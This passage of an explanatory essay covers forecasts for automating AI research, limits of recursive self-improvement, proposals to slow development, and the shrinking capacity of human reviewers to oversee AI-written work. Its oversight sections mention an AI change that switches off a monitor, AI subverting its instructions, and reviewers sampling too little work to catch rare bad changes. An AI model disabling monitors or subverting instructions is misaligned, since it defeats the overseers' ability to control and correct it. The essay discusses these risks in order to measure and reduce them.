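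Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, is more optimistic about the supply of ideas. He thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that AI already does well, where persistence and connecting neighbouring fields turn up many easy results that people missed. The simpler 3-SAT refutation may be one of these. But unlike checking a proof, testing an idea in AI can take a lot of computing power, so agents could find many overlooked ideas and still have to wait for chips to test them.

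### A microphone beside its own speaker

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, raises a different worry, which more chips wouldn't solve. He accepts that reinforcement learning has made models much better at tasks with checkable answers, including code, but he doesn't think this shows they are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves exponentially. Agents with the same training also tend to converge on the same ideas. He compares a closed loop of such agents to a microphone that picks up its own speaker until the echoes turn into noise.

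Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Every self-improvement loop needs a signal to replace human judgement about what counts as better, and something has to produce that signal and change it when it stops working. He thinks a model can't yet produce equally good signals for every part of its own design.

His best evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026, in which AI agents tried to answer questions from human-written papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference, but weren't public yet. The agents couldn't see the papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could build the software they needed, but they ignored feedback and kept going when an approach had clearly failed. The graders may have favoured their own approach, since they had already answered each question themselves. But that bias is unlikely to explain why agents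 continued with failed approaches, and the post-training agents that stuck to their first strategy had the same problem.

The microphone comparison describes R-Zero well, because the model ended up training on its own mistakes. It fits an agent that runs real experiments less well, because the result of a training run comes from outside the agent and can contradict what the agent expected. Convergence is also a problem, but Wen and colleagues reduced it by giving each agent a different starting direction, and a laboratory could mix models from different companies. Salvaggio himself says that supplying enough variety isn't impossible.

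His question about the signal is harder to answer. Agents can work toward a score without human help, but the score can stop reflecting what people want, as with the tax model. Cunningham and colleagues consider a version of this problem in which AI rapidly gets better at the narrow skills that improve algorithms, while its broader abilities lag for lack of data. Such a laboratory could make training a thousand times as efficient and still have a model that gives the wrong answer when asked whether the plumber's van is a business expense.

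### Who would still be needed?

If AI could do all the research, a shortage of chips would slow it down, but wouldn't by itself create a need for human researchers, because they would need the same chips to test their ideas. If ideas became harder for AI to find, they would presumably become harder for people to find too.

A shortage of computing power makes it more valuable to choose the right experiments. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 proposed experiments and enough chips to run 100. If 5% of the experiments that AI picks succeed, and a person can raise that to 6%, the person increases the laboratory's output by a fifth. But if the AI chooses just as well as the person, the laboratory can do without the person, however few chips it has.

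People outside the laboratory might matter more than researchers, even if they know nothing about training a model, because they build the power stations and data centres and decide whether to allow them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

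## When could the dependence end, and could people choose to keep it?

Most forecasts of when AI could take over AI research assume nobody decides to slow it down. Their dates range from 2027 to the next century, partly because forecasters are predicting different things.

### Dates in 2027 and 2028

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced this target in the autumn of 2025 along with the research-intern goal, according to The Information. OpenAI reports "strong progress" towards it but gives no calculation to support the date. The planned system would work under human supervision, so if it arrives on time, OpenAI will need much less human labour but will still depend on people, by choice, for direction and authority. OpenAI also says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

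The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a more advanced milestone, and sooner. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By its definition, a company has one when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the best researchers in the world without AI. This is close to Cotra's parity, but it compares AI with the world's best researchers. People could still be useful at that point, since a company with both might do better than one with AI alone.

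The group used several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Research judgement keeps improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| The uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's automation levels keep rising | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per point of capability keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, filtered to fit METR's estimate | February 2027 |

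In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that they extrapolated uplift for coding in August by estimating how long uplift minus one takes to double. If it doubles every six months, an uplift of 2 becomes 3 after six months, 5 after a year and 9 after 18 months.

The last method in the table starts from the group's existing detailed simulation of AI progress. It keeps only the runs in which AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026, which is how the group interprets METR's findings about Anthropic. Even in the most aggressive forecaster's version of the simulation, this had less than a 4% chance of happening. Filtering makes sense if only the simulation's settings were wrong, but the group thinks its structure may be wrong, in which case the remaining runs would have the same flaw.

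The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use data from Anthropic. METR wouldn't be surprised if progress at Anthropic were only 1.3 times as fast as before. In that case, several of these dates would move later together.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, extrapolated Anthropic's automation index in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The mid-2027 date is a fair extension of the data. If tasks follow a bell curve and progress continues as it did between February and August 2026, the share of work that Claude leads would rise from 26% to over 99% within a year. The date for near-full automation has much less support, because Anthropic found no fully automated work in August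 and so there isn't yet a trend to extend.

### Mostly too slow

These forecasters have published enough predictions for us to judge their records. The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year, but its median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to 75%. OpenAI's revenue had grown slightly faster than predicted, but the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached only 74.5% by mid-2025, short of the predicted 85%, and AI was helping software research less than the scenario assumed.

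The group has since moved its dates both earlier and later. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he saw a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and three months later he thought one was likely in 2027. A date that moves this much in three months could easily move again, though it is reasonable to revise a forecast after a surprising report.

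Todd made the opposite error from *AI 2027* and underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says he predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026. Most others did worse. In December 2024, the median answer from over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation of the result could take several years. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

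Cotra made a similar mistake to Todd's. In January 2026 she predicted that at the end of the year the best model would have a time horizon of about 24 hours on software tasks, at 50% success. Cotra (2026) describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March METR had already measured about 12 hours, though with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and her forecast looked much too cautious.

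Most of these misses concern tests with answers that a program can check. They are a good reason not to dismiss a forecast for coding or mathematics just because it sounds extreme. They are less informative about research judgement, which full automation also requires and where METR found models weaker.

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that in November the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The first real check on the earliest dates comes in mid-2027. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic's prediction of human-level general AI would be clearly wrong if AI obviously can't fully or almost fully automate AI research by the start of July 2027.

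### Arguments for a later date

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which Kwa published in February, deliberately makes conservative assumptions. Software efficiency rises fivefold a year and doesn't speed up beyond that. AI approaches full automation without ever reaching it, and the tasks that remain can't be skipped or replaced by others. If AI does a share $f$ of the work almost instantly, research then goes

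$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

times as fast. That is ten times as fast at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. People would still set the pace at that point, because everything would wait for the last 1%.

Kwa wrote the model in about 15 hours and presents it modestly. Nine months later, METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which is hard to reconcile with steady growth in efficiency. The same model would probably give an earlier date today.

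Academics have given much later dates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for human-level general AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. The answers also varied a lot with whether the survey asked for a year or a probability. Neither year deserves much weight, because the researchers surveyed in 2024 seem to have been far off about mathematics.

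Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes the most careful recent case against that date but gives no date of his own. He tests whether AI could have made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast. Adding people helps less than speeding up the same people, and Redwood's rule implies that a team's speed grows roughly with the square root of its headcount. A team working seven times as fast would therefore match one about 49 times as large, so Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. Tadepalli doubts that its researchers would agree. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 40% of their headcount to keep their AI, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3.

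This is a useful check, but OpenAI's question compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2, which was already capable, so the gain over having no AI must be larger than 1.3, perhaps much larger.

Tadepalli also points out that Google has caught up on public benchmarks. If better internal models were driving progress, a company with weaker ones should have fallen further behind. He admits that Google may still trail in what it hasn't released. His strongest point is that METR's report covers only AI research. An AI that replaces AI researchers might still lack the data to match experts in other fields. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the report as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

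### Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic describes three ways this could go. In the first, the trend stalls, because good judgement doesn't come from more data and computing, or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, AI does most of the work while people still set directions and judge results, and a company of 100 people can do what once took 10,000 or even 100,000. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, the pace of progress depends on computing power, and people mostly check on a "virtual lab" that AI runs.

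Anthropic wrote in June that the first future was unlikely and that the evidence pointed to the second. The second could last a long time if AI never learns to choose problems well. Even if AI does learn to, people could insist on keeping the dependence as a policy.

### Slowing down on purpose

Some of the people building these systems want that policy. In his essay "We must pace the frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to coordinate on slowing development. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its internal risk teams have. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprinted the staff statement "Pacing the Frontier" in his newsletter. Its signatories, who include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, warn that AI could improve faster than people can understand or control,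 and argue that society may need "the option to buy time". They also acknowledge that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They think companies aren't on track to give a superhuman AI researcher the right goals, and that letting one with the wrong goals improve itself would be extremely dangerous.

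A company can also decide in advance what should worry it, as Anthropic did when it set a threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed that threshold. If they had, Anthropic's announcement on 10 November came almost four months late. At twice the old pace, progress made during that delay would previously have taken nearly eight months.

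US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. An article in the magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban would also be hard to define. If "recursive self-improvement" covers any AI that helps with AI research, the ban would outlaw the daily work of every leading laboratory. If it covers only research with no human involvement, a company might comply by having someone click "approve".

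The main objection to slowing down is that a pause by one company would mostly let others take the lead. Anthropic shares this worry, though it would like the world to have the option of slowing down. It says it expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A joint pause would need rules for what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, and each side would have to verify that the others had stopped. Countries have reached agreements like this on missiles, but it took them decades, and a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. OpenAI adds that automated research could help make AI safe, so a delay could also hold back safety work.

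Another practical problem is that when one model is restricted, researchers can use its chips for other models, as OpenAI's records show. On 7 August, early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led the company to restrict where researchers could run it. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59%. Allocation to other models rose by 17%, which made up about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that total use fell by only about 2%. The restriction may still have achieved its purpose, since it was meant to secure one model. But a rule meant to slow research overall would have to limit total computing.

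### Twenty-four minutes a week

Even if laboratories keep people in charge, those people could have little time to check the work. In Anthropic's second future, 100 people oversee work that once took 10,000. If they did nothing but review it, each would have 24 minutes to check what once took a person 40 hours. If the work once took 100,000 people, each would have under two and a half minutes. This has already begun at Anthropic, where human code review became a bottleneck once Claude wrote most of the code.

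People could review a random sample of changes, which would work well for catching mistakes that recur often. If they carefully check 1% of all changes, they have a 95% chance of seeing a mistake that an agent makes 300 times. But they have only a 1% chance of seeing a bad change that happens only once, such as one that switches off a monitor. Laboratories therefore need to identify dangerous changes before anyone reads them, and they increasingly rely on other AI systems to do this.

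In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define oversight as both understanding the research and using that understanding to control it, so approving work without understanding it doesn't count. They call the difference between the oversight a laboratory needs and the oversight it achieves the "oversight gap".

Automation could shrink this gap, because agents leave detailed logs and software can monitor everything they do, which human employees would hardly accept. It could also widen the gap, because researchers who stop writing code gradually lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing.

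Human approval can probably stay meaningful for a small number of large decisions, such as whether to start a training run or release a model, if the people involved have time and independent evidence. But as research speeds up, a review of the same length delays more work. If a laboratory does in a week what used to take a month, a two-week review holds up work that used to take two months. A company under pressure from competitors will be tempted to shorten the review.

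### Measuring how much people still matter

Chan and colleagues propose more than a dozen measures of automation and its effects. Several of them could show that a laboratory's dependence on people is shrinking:

| Measure | What a shrinking dependence would look like |
|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Less time on experiments, then less on choosing them |
| Number of researchers | Flat or falling while research output grows |
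| Capital's share of research spending | More money for computing, relatively less for pay |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | AI moves from giving advice to making the choice |
| Lists of what AI may do | Agents can start large runs without permission |

Companies could start fairly easily with the first measure and the last two. Recording incidents in which AI subverts its instructions takes more work, and rechecking past work to find out how many errors human reviewers missed takes the most. Chan and colleagues want governments to collect the sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals, while outside groups estimate headcounts and computing from public sources.

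These figures mean little alone and are more informative in combination. A laboratory might hire more researchers because AI has made each one more valuable, so its headcount could rise while its need for any one researcher fell. It would be a serious warning if AI made more of the important decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work. Outsiders also need to see the evidence. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to obtain the full version of METR's report on Anthropic, by subpoena if necessary.

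It would also help to know how often people overrule the AI and how often they are right to. If they never overrule it, the AI's work may be excellent, or they may have stopped checking it. A laboratory could find out which by inserting changes it knows are bad and counting how many its reviewers catch.
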